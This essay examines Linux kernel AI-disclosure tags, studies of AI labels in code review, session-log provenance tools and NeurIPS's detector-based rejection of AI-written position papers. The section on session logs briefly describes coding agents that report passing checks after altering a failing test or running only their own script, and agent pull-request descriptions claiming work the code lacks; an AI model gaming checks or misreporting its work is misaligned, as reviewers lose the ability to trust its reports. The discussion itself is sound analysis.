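Jeff Layton went further than Brauner on 2 July and posted a patch to remove the requirement. He argued that not everyone followed it, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had explained why the project wanted the information. He later said he had no strong preference about keeping the tag but wanted to know what people meant to do with it. The design depends on that use. Counting AI-assisted patches over the years requires a standard tag in the permanent history and nearly complete compliance, but a maintainer deciding how to read an incoming patch only needs a sentence in the email.

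The most serious objection was that the rule depends on contributors' honesty. In a message that Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) quotes, Vlastimil Babka argued that nobody can enforce it. A contributor can deny having used AI, and nobody can definitely prove otherwise, even when the patch shows every sign of it. Babka thought this had probably already happened in memory management. If only patches that disclose AI use draw extra suspicion, the rule penalises the people who comply, and they will stop. He wanted maintainers to be free to give apparent AI slop (AI output that its sender has barely checked) the lowest priority on their own judgment, without relying on a tag.

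### What maintainers used it for

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases and several of its subsystems, answered Layton within the hour. In the message, which Koolstra quotes, he wrote that if people weren't following the rule, the project should get them to follow it. Anyone who disliked the advertising could put a made-up name in the tag. He wanted to know when someone had used a model so that he could review the patch accordingly, and he already found the tag useful for many patches. If he suspected that someone had left it out, he could ask, and if they lied, "that's on them".

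Laurent Pinchart likewise used the information to decide how to review and prioritize a patch, according to the exchange that Boris Burkov (2026) reproduces. For that, he needed only something he could read when the patch arrived, which didn't have to be a tag.

Both describe their own practice, so this is better evidence than a general argument that disclosure is good. But neither says what they do differently with such a patch.

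Pinchart also replied to Babka that kernel development depends on trust, and that contributors who deceive maintainers can expect them to demand more before accepting a patch, or to reject it outright. He hoped that most people who knew about the rule would obey it even if it put them at some disadvantage. If AI makes developers as productive as its supporters claim, he added, they can put up with a slightly harder review. Stoakes had tried demanding more of a contributor. When he saw what he considered overwhelming evidence that someone was submitting slop, he told them they would have to earn back trust. Other developers disagreed, and the discussion became long and draining. He now expects maintainers to give newcomers no trust at first and let them earn it.

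Babka is right that proof is hard to get, but maintainers can trust a contributor less without it. Another reply to Brauner conceded that enforcement is impossible but said it is still easy to catch people using AI irresponsibly. That seems plausible for careless drafts. A contributor who checks an AI draft thoroughly and leaves out the tag will usually go undetected, but that contributor's patches are also less of a worry. Maintainers' suspicion therefore probably falls more on bad patches than on undisclosed AI, which may be what they would prefer. It is unfair to beginners whose unaided work looks like slop.

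### Recording how the author used AI

Some of the disagreement came from uncertainty about what the tag covered. Burkov listed seven ways of using a model and said which he thought called for a tag:

| Use of the model | Burkov's practice |
|---|---|
| Generate the whole patch from a prompt | Tags it |
| Write the patch, with the author reviewing every line | Tags it |
| Explore possible designs before the author writes the patch | Has not tagged it |
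| Debug or reproduce a problem before the author writes the fix | Has not tagged it |
| Review a patch that the author wrote | Has not tagged it |
| Research part of the existing code | Hopes most people agree that no tag is needed |
| Supply a search engine's AI summary | Hopes most people agree that no tag is needed |

He offered to start tagging the middle three if that was the rule, but feared that nearly every patch would then carry the tag, making it meaningless. His line roughly separates AI-drafted patches from the rest. It also gives the first two uses the same tag, although a reviewer would surely most like to know which of the two had happened.

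Several developers wanted the tag to include more detail. Pinchart (2026) quotes one proposal to add a short comment after "Assisted-by: LLM". The example comments ranged from translating the commit message, to generating test cases and cleaning up logic, to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does".

The last example is a joke, but it shows the problem with asking authors to grade their own understanding. The policy already requires them to review all AI-generated code, so anyone who wrote that comment would be admitting, in the message meant to get their patch accepted, that they broke the rules. Authors have good reason to disclose that AI translated their commit message, since a maintainer will hardly mind, but very little reason to disclose that they don't understand the code.

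When Jonathan Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, posted the shorter tag for approval on 22 July, Konstantin Ryabitsev, who helps run the kernel's development infrastructure, proposed having the agent write the disclosure instead of the author. He said it is easy to teach an agent to add notes such as "[design, codegen, tests]" by itself. This could make disclosure more consistent, because the notes would appear unless the author deleted them. However, they would record only what the model did and not what the author did afterwards. "Codegen", for example, fits both of the uses that Burkov tags.

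Plain prose in a commit message can tell a reader more than any tag in the dispute. In August 2026 Torvalds fixed a fault in a graphics driver after what he called a "debug session from hell". The commit message, which Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, credits the AI with much of the grunt work. It also records that the AI declared the problem unsolvable several times, that Torvalds kept pushing, and that he let it write the rest of the message. A reader learns who insisted that there was a solution and what the AI contributed to finding it. But the account is Torvalds's own, and an unknown contributor could have a model invent a similar one.

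Layton suggested that authors describe their AI use in the cover letter, where they would have room for nuance. In the exchange that Burkov answered, Stoakes objected on practical grounds that a maintainer can spot a standard tag at once and search for it, but can't do either with "vague paragraphs". Pinchart preferred the cover letter, or the space below a patch's dividing line, where authors can leave comments that don't enter the commit history. Ryabitsev had taken a similar position a year earlier in *[RFC PATCH] docs* (2025), a thread about the first proposals for such a tag.

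### Ten months from agreement to removal

Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, was nervous about applying Brauner's simplification because he didn't think it was his role to set this kind of policy. He also said that at least one maintainer was removing Assisted-by tags from patches before applying them, and asked whether the shorter tag would stop this. Removing the tag hides the disclosure from anyone who later reads the commit history, though reviewers on the mailing list could still see it. A count of tagged commits therefore understates how often authors disclosed AI assistance.

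The shorter tag went into the documentation, but the next Maintainers Summit, held in Prague on 8 October 2026, agreed to drop it. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 non-merge commits in version 7.3, the release then in preparation, carried the tag, or about 10%. The true share of AI-assisted patches was surely much higher. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics subsystem, guessed that around 90% of contributors now use language models, though he was not estimating the share of patches.

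With such low compliance, a missing tag offers a reviewer almost no reassurance. If half of all patches had AI help and every tag were truthful, 10 out of 100 patches would carry the tag and another 40 would have had AI help without it. A reviewer should then put the chance that an untagged patch had AI help at 40 in 90, or 44%, barely below the 50% they would have assumed without checking for a tag. The tag itself is still informative, so Kroah-Hartman could go on giving tagged patches a different kind of review. But those patches would come from contributors who had read and followed the rules, who are probably not the ones he most needs to worry about.

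According to Linux Stans, some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet partly because they feared a backlash. Few maintainers were asking about AI use. Corbet wanted the meeting to choose between enforcing the rule and abolishing it. Torvalds suspected that embarrassment kept many developers quiet about their use of the tools, and worried that a compulsory tag might put them off using AI. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful. Thomas Gleixner suggested, half in jest, a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead, and Arnd Bergmann said such a tag would help him decide whom to spend time helping. Contributors could fake a Not-assisted-by tag just as easily, and would have more reason to.

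Levin, who had posted the original policy, sent a patch the next day to remove the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman, the tag's firmest defender in July, now supported removing it. Pinchart argued that the project still needed clear expectations about AI, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds answered that developers might as well give up compilers and write in assembly to prove they understood their programs. He expected people to understand what they were doing, whatever tools they used.

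Linuxiac cautioned on 16 October that Levin's patch was not yet final. The Linux kernel documentation now has no section on the tag. The rest of the policy remains. Agents may not sign off, and the human submitter must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

Some news coverage overstated the change. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), for instance, relays a claim that people no longer have to declare their AI use. Under a separate kernel document, contributors are still asked to disclose generated content, as a reply to Layton's July patch had pointed out, and the October change did not alter that document. The summit concluded, in a passage quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), that maintainers still want to know how an author made a patch and that the author should tell them in the cover letter. The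 project gave up a standard, searchable mark in the permanent history but still expects authors to be open with reviewers.

LPAR, a blog hostile to the change, objects that when serious defects turn up, nobody will readily know whether AI-generated code caused them. Some information is lost, but the tags could not have shown this reliably, because only a tenth of commits had them and some were stripped. The mailing lists keep public archives, so anyone investigating a single defect can often still find the original cover letter. Counting AI use across thousands of patches would be far harder.

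### Understanding, without a test for it

Torvalds cares whether authors understand their code, which is close to what the reviewers in the survey wanted. He has not said how maintainers should check this. Signed-off-by lines don't certify understanding, the Assisted-by tag doesn't measure it, and a cover letter contains only what the author chooses to include. Maintainers can still ask questions on the mailing list, as they always have, and judge the answers.

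Torvalds posted ten patches that month to relieve a slowdown that occurs when many processors read the same file. Under his direction, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation, and had reviewed the code. He ran the benchmarks himself. According to Slashdot, reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in a particular order, and raised concerns about how the patches affect the freeing of memory. Torvalds handed further development to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same bottleneck before.

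Hardly anyone understands the kernel better than Torvalds, and he had been open about the AI's part. The patches still had a serious fault, which other people found by reading the code. Experienced programmers also write race conditions without AI, so the episode is weak evidence against AI drafting. It is better evidence that a second person needs to read a patch even when reviewers can take the author's understanding for granted.

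Kernel developers are also adding automated checks that don't depend on the author. A bot called Sashiko reviews patches, and developers have secured a budget to run several leading AI models on each patch to filter out false findings, according to Posch (2026) in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*.

### Bans, and a duty to explain

Posch writes that most open-source projects have banned or sharply limited AI contributions, but gives no count. QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer imitate another, adopted a ban in June 2025. Its maintainers argued that because the legal status of a model's output was unsettled, a contributor could not credibly certify the right to submit it, as the DCO requires. Developers could still use AI for research or debugging as long as none of its output went into the patch. The kernel also uses the DCO but leaves that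 legal judgment to each person who signs. QEMU's rule is simpler for a maintainer to apply when a contributor discloses using AI, but it is no easier to enforce against undisclosed use.

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids them to record it in an "assisted-by" line, according to a description that Pinchart quoted in July. The kernel reached roughly the same position three months later.

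LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, lets contributors use any tool they like, but they must read and review the output before asking anyone else to, and should be able to answer questions about their work during review. A reviewer can ask why a line is needed and reject the patch if the contributor has no good answer. But the exchange is in writing, so the contributor may be using a model to answer.

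## Whether AI labels and session logs change what reviewers do

Greg Kroah-Hartman said he reviewed kernel patches differently when he knew a model had helped write them, but nobody compared his reviews with and without an AI label. Researchers have made that comparison with other programmers by showing them identical code under different labels.

### Identical code under different labels

On sites such as GitHub, a participant in a code review can propose replacement code that someone else accepts with one click. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 developers to accept or reject such a replacement. A label credited it to a human for some developers and to an AI for others. Some replacements were wrong, and the code was either simple or complex. Developers accepted wrong replacements more often when the code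 was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and there was no good evidence that it mattered more for complex code.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, found that participants fixed more bugs when told that an AI had written the code. The study had only 28 participants, most of them students. Each received three small Java programs in which GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, had written parts of the code. The researchers had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make mistakes. The half who were told beforehand that Copilot had written the code fixed 57.7% of the bugs on average, compared with 44.6% in the other group, and reported putting in more effort. Of the 14 people who weren't told, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised an AI wrote the code.

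Part of the explanation is probably what participants could do when they suspected a problem. Tang and colleagues gave them 20 minutes per program and let them run the code, step through it and rewrite it. Participants in the larger experiment had one proposed change to accept or reject. If a reviewer cannot follow the logic of a change, knowing that an AI wrote it does not help them much in judging it.

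Suspicion also couldn't lead participants in the smaller experiment to reject correct code, because every piece of code they had to check contained a bug. In ordinary review, a more suspicious reviewer will reject some correct code, and Singh and colleagues counted those mistakes. The smaller result may also be partly luck. Its p-value was 0.042, so a difference at least that large would appear about 4% of the time even if telling people made no difference, and the researchers compared the two groups on many other measures. Only eight of the 28 participants had used Copilot before, so they may have learned something from being told that an AI wrote the code, which a reviewer in 2026 already assumes.

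Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 professionals while they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which passages had the label between participants. Reviewers looked at a passage for longer when it had the label. The difference was negligible for very short passages but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complex 25-line passage. The label did not change the length of reviewers' eye jumps, which the researchers use as a measure of thoroughness. The researchers did not measure whether the extra time helped reviewers find more faults.

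A game developer in the study explained why he would stop at odd code with an AI label. If a person had gone to the effort of writing it, he said, "there's probably a reason behind it". Reviewers have traditionally taken effort as a sign of thought, but he didn't do so when the code was labeled as AI-written.

Twelve of the 32 said they looked for different things in labelled code, and what they looked for depended on how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it more expected sound logic and checked for poor style or inconsistency with the rest of the program, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. If the first group misses logical errors that the second group catches, the two changes can cancel out in an average, and an experiment that counts only decisions will then find no effect. This may partly explain the result of the larger experiment, though its design can't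 show whether it does.

### The cost of disclosing

Outside software, there is more evidence that disclosing AI use hurts the person who discloses it. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, in which more than 5,000 people consistently put less trust in someone who admitted using AI. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, though it fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. People trusted someone even less when a third party had exposed their AI use.

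The evidence from code review is less discouraging. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The whole penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. Butler and colleagues ran their own experiment in late 2025 with 447 engineers at Microsoft, 97.8% of whom used AI to generate code. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels stating the author's rank and whether the author had used AI.

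The AI label made no detectable difference to any rating or to the number of comments reviewers left. The author's rank did affect the ratings. On the study's competence scale, a senior title raised an author's score by 0.178, while disclosing AI use changed it by −0.034, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Reviewers also rated the same code as more readable and more secure when they were told a senior engineer had written it. This is roughly the pattern to expect if reviewers can no longer rely on good writing and judge by reputation instead, as some researchers fear.

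Butler and colleagues did not check that every participant noticed the AI label, which was a line in a short commit message. Some clearly did, because 28 of 238 written comments on the AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. The label's wording, that the author "used AI", could also mean anything from a spelling check to a complete draft. Rahman and colleagues instead asked about changes that an AI had mainly generated, and their respondents mostly trusted these less. In their other paper, they found no evidence that more experienced reviewers were more willing to accept AI-drafted code without an explanation. Familiarity with AI may still soften the penalty.

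### The incentive to stay silent

An author who expects to lose trust by disclosing AI use can weigh that loss against the risk of being found out. Suppose the author loses an amount of trust *d* by disclosing and a larger amount *e* if exposed, and the chance of exposure is *p*. Concealment then loses *p* × *e* on average, which is less than *d* whenever *p* is less than *d*/*e*. If exposure loses three times as much trust as disclosure, an author who cares only about trust will conceal when the chance of exposure is below one in three. The 11 people out of 14 who failed to recognise Copilot's code had no reason to look for signs of AI, but many busy reviewers have no reason to look either.

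Many authors follow disclosure rules even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. If they are also the ones who check their drafts, the label will mislead reviewers, because labelled drafts will have been checked more carefully than unlabelled AI drafts. Suppose AI drafted 60 of 100 code changes, and authors checked 30 of those drafts carefully but barely looked at the other 30. If they disclose AI use for half of the carefully checked drafts but only a tenth of the barely checked ones, the reviewer sees 18 labelled changes, of which 15 were checked carefully and 3 were barely checked. The other 27 barely checked drafts are among the 82 changes with no label.

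| | Barely checked AI drafts | All changes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an AI label | 3 | 18 | 17% |
| Without a label | 27 | 82 | 33% |

In this example, a reviewer who gives extra attention to labelled changes will spend most of it on the work of careful authors. Reviewers would do better to examine the unlabelled changes more closely. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on careful authors being more willing than careless ones to disclose. The result could reverse if careless authors disclose because their drafts are easier to recognise.

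Journals that ask authors to declare AI use create the same incentive, and an editor usually sees less of how a paper was produced than a maintainer sees of how a patch was. Measuring under-reporting requires comparing the declarations with an estimate of real use, usually from an AI detector. The gap between the two is not a reliable measure of how many authors were dishonest, because detectors respond to wording. A detector may flag an author who wrote the paper and had a model polish the English, which not every journal requires authors to declare. It may also miss an author who took the whole argument from a model and rewrote it by hand.

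Companies can label AI-assisted changes automatically rather than rely on people to be honest about using AI. But once almost every change has the label, as at the company that set its engineers a productivity target, it no longer helps a reviewer decide which changes to read closely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to work out which review decision a label should influence before they adopt one. It also points out that a label doesn't verify the code. Someone still has to examine it, and they may want to know much more than whether the author used AI.

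### What the tools record

Several tools now record the provenance of work as it happens. Most teams store their code's history in Git, a program whose git blame command shows who last changed each line. The command can't show whether a human, an AI or both made the change, as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format for recording this. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published it in January as a draft for comment. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists other backers, including Google's Jules and the tracking tool Git AI. It describes the format as "a standard way to check in prompts with every commit", which Cognition acknowledges is a little reductive.

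Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to stop an online shop from refunding customers more than they paid. Before starting, the developer installs hooks, which are small scripts that the agent's software runs at set moments, such as after an edit. When the agent changes the refund code, a hook records which lines changed, which model made the change and which conversation led to it. One tool that follows Cursor's format, the *agent-trace CLI*, at first stores these records only on the developer's machine, not in the shared repository.

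The developer then corrects three lines by hand and commits the change, and the tool links its notes to that commit. *agentdiff*, for example, saves a permanent record with the agent's name, the model, an excerpt from the prompt and the exact line numbers. The *agent-trace CLI* can share its records through Git notes, which are comments attached to a commit without altering it. An invented and simplified record might look like this:

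```
File:         refunds/calculate.py
Lines 41-67:  AI (model name, session 12)
Lines 68-70:  human
Prompt:       "Never refund more than the customer paid"
```

A reviewer puzzled by a line of code can find the AI session that produced it and, if the team kept the conversation, read what the developer asked for. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* shows how to write and read records that link code to sessions with Claude Code. It suggests these records could also help a maintainer who later wants to know what a piece of code was for.

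A tool from a company called Entire records much more. When an agent's work goes into a commit, the tool saves a "checkpoint" on a separate branch of the repository. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) describes the checkpoint as containing the transcript, the prompts, the files the agent touched and the tools it called. A reviewer can learn where the text came from using the line numbers alone, but the transcript also lets them follow what the agent tried along the way.

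### What a log proves about the author

If the hooks worked and nobody altered the records, a reviewer can tell which lines came from which session. Even this is hard to establish. Weis, Welter and Apel, who present the recording tool FlightRecorder, say that the usage data in existing research can't be used to distinguish an agent's changes from automatic completions or human edits. The record may also list a developer as the human author of code they copied from a chatbot in a web browser.

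The larger limitation is that reading code leaves hardly any trace. If an hour passes between the agent's last edit and the commit, the author may have spent it studying the change or doing something else. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore treats provenance and answerability separately. Even a perfect record of which lines an AI wrote doesn't show whether the author could rewrite them all from memory or has never opened the file. A paper's version history has much the same limitation.

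The author's messages to the AI can be better evidence. In the experiment with the Trio library, people who asked the assistant about the code it had generated did far better on the later quiz than people who delegated everything. A full transcript would show a reviewer which of these the author did. In the refund example, an author who asks what happens when a customer pays with two cards has evidently thought of that case. But this evidence would probably get weaker if reviewers began to reward it, because an author can add a few intelligent questions in seconds without reading the answers.

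### What a log can tell a reviewer about the code

The case for session logs is stronger when the reviewer uses them to check the work itself. In *Information Needs in Code Review*, Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) assess whether a log could supply each of eleven things reviewers want to know about a change. They rate only one as answered directly by the log, namely which agent, model and prompt produced the change. For most of the others, the log contains evidence that the reviewer still has to interpret. The first two columns of the table below follow their analysis.

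| What the reviewer wants to know | What the log contains | What the reviewer still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change work? | The checks the agent ran after its last edit, the results, and who wrote the checks | Whether the checks cover the behaviour that matters |
| Why make it this way? | The agent's stated reasoning before each edit | Whether the reasoning is sound and the author agrees with it |
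| Were there alternatives? | Edits that the agent made and then undid | Whether there was a better option that it never tried |
| Was the change needed? | Whether the agent saw a failure before its first edit | Whether that failure was worth fixing |
| Who has the expertise to judge it? | Nothing | Whom to ask |

The first row is probably the most useful. An agent can truthfully report that all checks passed when the only check was a short script it wrote, or after it changed a failing test. A reviewer who sees only the finished code and the agent's description may not notice, but a log shows what ran and when. Descriptions can also be false. Estes and colleagues cite an analysis by Gong and colleagues of 23,247 pull requests from AI agents, in which the most common mismatch between description and code was a description of work that the code did not contain.

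None of this requires the author to have understood anything, so it fits the view that testable work needs little evidence about its author. A conscientious author can also use the same log to check the draft before submitting it.

The agent's stated reasoning needs more caution. Estes and colleagues want any log summary to label this reasoning as the agent's explanation and keep it separate from the recorded results. If an agent writes "I checked that no other function uses this value," the evidence for that claim is the record of the search, if there was one.

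### Getting the log to someone who will read it

Raw logs are often too long to read during a review. Estes and colleagues propose a short summary beside the code, in which each item cites the log step it came from. A program would confirm that the step exists and contains the quoted text. It might not be able to confirm that the summary drew the right conclusion from that text, so a reviewer would still need to open the log for anything important.

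Logs can also expose passwords or internal web addresses that an agent read while it worked, so Estes and colleagues say that teams must remove sensitive material before posting anything from the log. Authors also have reason to worry because the log preserves their basic questions and bad ideas. A junior developer who knows that the whole team can read the session may take an embarrassing question to a different chatbot, or not ask it. The log would then look tidier, but the author might be less well informed. Keeping the records on the developer's machine avoids this, but it lets the author choose what the reviewer sees.

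Tampering is partly a technical problem. *agentdiff* signs each record cryptographically, so anyone with the matching public key can detect later changes. The signature does not show that the record was complete or true when the tool signed it. An author who controls the machine can switch off the hooks, and the lines the AI writes in the meantime will appear to be human work. *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) is a draft of a standard that would combine file attribution with session replay, which would at least let a reader check whether the conversation and the code are consistent.

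Records also get lost without anyone intending to deceive. Many teams combine several commits into one when they merge a change, and notes attached to the original commits may not carry over to the new one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a record that disappears during ordinary merging leaves "a confident but incomplete history". People can also remove records themselves. Corbet said at least one kernel maintainer was removing the Assisted-by tag.

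A complete session log doesn't help a reviewer who never opens it. Estes and colleagues cite research by Duma and colleagues, which found that most pull requests from agents got no review, and that other agents often did the reviews that took place. In many projects, the most likely human reader of a session log may therefore be someone investigating a failure months later. The log may well be useful then, but the project will already have approved the change.

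### Whether logs improve review

No published study seems to have tested whether session logs help human reviewers find defects. Treude and Baltes collected 50 documents from companies, open-source projects and individual developers about how AI agents are changing pull requests. Twenty-two included complaints that the prompts and decisions behind AI-generated code were getting lost, but none reported a test of whether session logs help. The complaints came mainly from vendors, including Entire, which sells a product meant to solve the problem, so they are weak evidence that logs would help reviewers.

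Tests with automated reviewers give some reason to doubt that more information is always better. According to Estes and colleagues, Jain and colleagues found that programs that check AI-written patches chose better ones when given the agent's log, but that the agent's reasoning could mislead them. Guo and colleagues found that the full log did not give the best balance between catching incorrect patches and accepting correct ones. Human reviewers might cope better or worse, but the earlier experiments, in which fluent explanations made people rely too heavily on AI advice, suggest that they would have some of the same trouble.

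Two teams plan to test whether session logs change what reviewers do. Treude and Baltes will give developers an AI-generated change alone, with its prompt, with a short summary of the reasoning, or with the full session record. They will measure defects found, false alarms, correct decisions and time. Estes and colleagues will compare reviews of the code alone, the code with the raw log, and the code with their extracted summary. Their main measure is how often reviewers approve incorrect changes. This is a sensible choice because a log that made reviewers faster and more confident would look like a success on most other measures, even if they were approving more mistakes.

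For now, the closest evidence about human reviewers comes from the eye-tracking study, where each AI label included the one-sentence prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Khojah and colleagues had added the prompt mainly for realism, but 14 of the 32 participants used it in their reviews. Five treated it as a requirement and went back and forth between it and the code to check that they matched, seven used it as documentation to understand the code, and two did both. Checking code against a prompt will show when the AI misread its instructions, but not when the author asked for the wrong thing, since the code will still match the prompt.

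One participant noticed that the prompt and the code did not match, and asked the author, "did you actually intend to have this code?" Seeing the prompt let the reviewer ask a more precise question than the code alone would have allowed, but only the author knew what they had meant to submit and whether they had noticed the difference.

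## The NeurIPS position papers whose authors had to show their drafts

A referee can't test an argument about what researchers ought to do by running it, as a code reviewer can with code. In 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, decided it could no longer take authors' word for who had written such arguments. It rejected 178 papers because it believed AI had written too much of them. For another 123, it told authors to produce evidence of their own work or face rejection.

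### Why the chairs wanted the authors' own writing

Most NeurIPS papers report work the authors have done, such as building and testing a new method. A position paper argues for a view about what the field should do, for example that laboratories should publish their failed experiments. In its call for papers, NeurIPS asked for a central claim that fits into fewer than three sentences, supported by reasoning, experiments or a synthesis of earlier work. When it announced the 2026 track, NeurIPS (2026) promised to put more weight on how well authors argued, not only on whether a paper would start a discussion.

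The call also required people to write the final paper, with AI limited to "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes to the main text". Authors could still use AI in the research behind it. When they submitted, they had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. The handbook for the conference's main track, by contrast, let authors write with any tool, as long as they made sure that everything in the paper was correct and original (NeurIPS, 2026).

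The position track's chairs defend their stricter rule in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, a NeurIPS (2026) blog post. They write that AI text is often slick but can drift from what the authors meant, and that referees have to check it if the authors don't. They add that when the text is good, it is unclear who deserves the credit.

The chairs accept that an author could use AI responsibly, by verifying every line and letting the model only rephrase human ideas. But the finished paper looks like one whose author verified nothing, so a referee has only the author's declaration to go on. The chairs thought declarations were not enough when so many submissions seemed to break the rule. Greiler described the same problem in code review.

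The chairs' best argument is about the burden on referees. A referee can judge whether an argument is sound without knowing who made it, as Schuklenk says, and a model can make a good argument. But a nine-page paper also contains dozens of factual claims and summaries of other people's work, most of which a referee takes on trust. An author who has worked through the paper will have caught some of the mistakes. If nobody has, the referee has to do that checking on a text that may have taken minutes to produce. The ban goes further than this argument requires, because it also excludes authors who did check. The chairs accept that because they see little benefit to the field in AI-written position papers.

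### How the detector scored the papers

An AI detector estimates from the text alone whether a model wrote it. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model, since models tend to choose likelier words than people do. Others are classifiers trained on many examples of human and machine writing. Unlike a plagiarism checker, an AI detector can't point to a copied source. Its statistical judgment about style can be wrong when a person happens to write like a model or when someone rewords a model's text.

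*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) collects the known failures of AI detectors. They are less accurate on paraphrased text and unfamiliar kinds of writing. Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that detectors were biased against people writing in English as a second language. OpenAI withdrew its detector that year because it was not accurate enough.

The chairs used Pangram, a newer commercial detector with a better record. Audits by the company and by outsiders put its false positive rate, the share of human texts it wrongly flags, below 0.1%. In *How do we know if writing is AI?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) ran Pangram on economics papers. It classified almost none of the papers from 2022 as AI, but it now flags at least one passage in almost half the papers in one large preprint collection.

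Pangram divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags windows with a probability above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of its windows flagged, so a paper can score 100% even if people wrote many of its sentences.

Of about 970 submissions, 273, or 28.2%, scored 100%. This surprised the chairs, who ran Pangram on other sets of papers for comparison:

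| Papers | Scored 100% | Scored 90% or more | Scored 50% or more | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 28.2% | 42.7% | 70.5% | 971 |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 8.2% | 11.9% | 28.5% | 536 |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 2.1% | 9.3% | 43.7% | 996 |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.6% | 996 |
| FAccT, 2025 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 204 |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 159 |

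FAccT is a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and many of its papers resemble position papers. Its 2022 papers came out before ChatGPT.

The most likely explanation for the high scores is that many authors had AI write much of their papers. Position papers need no experiments, so they are probably easier than most papers for a model to draft in full. But long windows also raise scores. Suppose a 6,000-word paper has 20 windows of 300 words, and AI wrote 100 words in each. Pangram might flag all 20, giving the paper a score of 100%. With 100-word windows, there would be 60, and Pangram might flag only the 20 that AI wrote, giving a score of 33%.

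The chairs therefore ran Pangram again with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to about 2%, and the share scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

Shorter windows give the detector less text to judge, so it also misses more AI writing. The chairs tested this on ten papers they had ChatGPT write. With the standard windows, all ten scored 100%. With 100-word windows, all ten scored at least 70% and seven scored at least 90%, but none scored 100%. With 50-word windows, none reached 90%. The chairs settled on 100 words, accepting that they would miss some AI-written papers to make fewer false accusations.

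### Rejections and requests for evidence

The chairs then combined the scores with other information about the authors:

| Pangram score | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several papers alone, or had another paper rejected without review | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | The author denied using AI or did not declare any use | 22 | Rejected |
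| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors sent evidence by 15 June |

Authors in the first three rows normally had no appeal. (About 123 papers scored 90% or more, so the chairs presumably counted some of them in the second row.)

Pangram flagged at least half the text of about 600 submissions when it used the shorter windows. Under these thresholds, the chairs acted on 301 papers, so the other 300 or so could still go to referees.

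The rule in the second row relies on circumstantial evidence. Someone who submits several papers alone in one round may well have had a model write them, but some people are prolific. Under the rule, an author could also lose the right to appeal because of a co-author's other paper.

The rule in the third row uses the author's own declaration as evidence. If an author admits to AI copy-editing, that permitted editing may explain a fairly high detector score. If an author denies using AI, either the denial is false or the detector is wrong, and the denial doesn't help the chairs decide which. An author who really had written every word could only have escaped rejection by falsely claiming to have used AI. That author could not appeal, while one who admitted using AI and scored 85% could usually send evidence.

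The rule may also make future declarations useless. Authors now know that admitting some AI use raises the score at which they get into trouble from 50% to 80%. The rule allows a little copy-editing, so everyone has a reason to declare it. Most may have done so already. The published figures imply that roughly 325 papers scored between 50% and 80%, and the rule on declarations caught only 22. This reverses last section's argument about incentives, because authors had good reason to disclose some AI use, though still none to disclose that AI had drafted the paper.

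### What the chairs' tests could show

None of the 159 FAccT papers from 2022 scored 50% or higher. If Pangram gave 2% of such papers a score that high, the chance of finding none among 159 would be only about 4%. So the detector probably doesn't often misclassify researchers' unaided writing as AI, at least with the standard windows, the only ones for which the chairs report this comparison.

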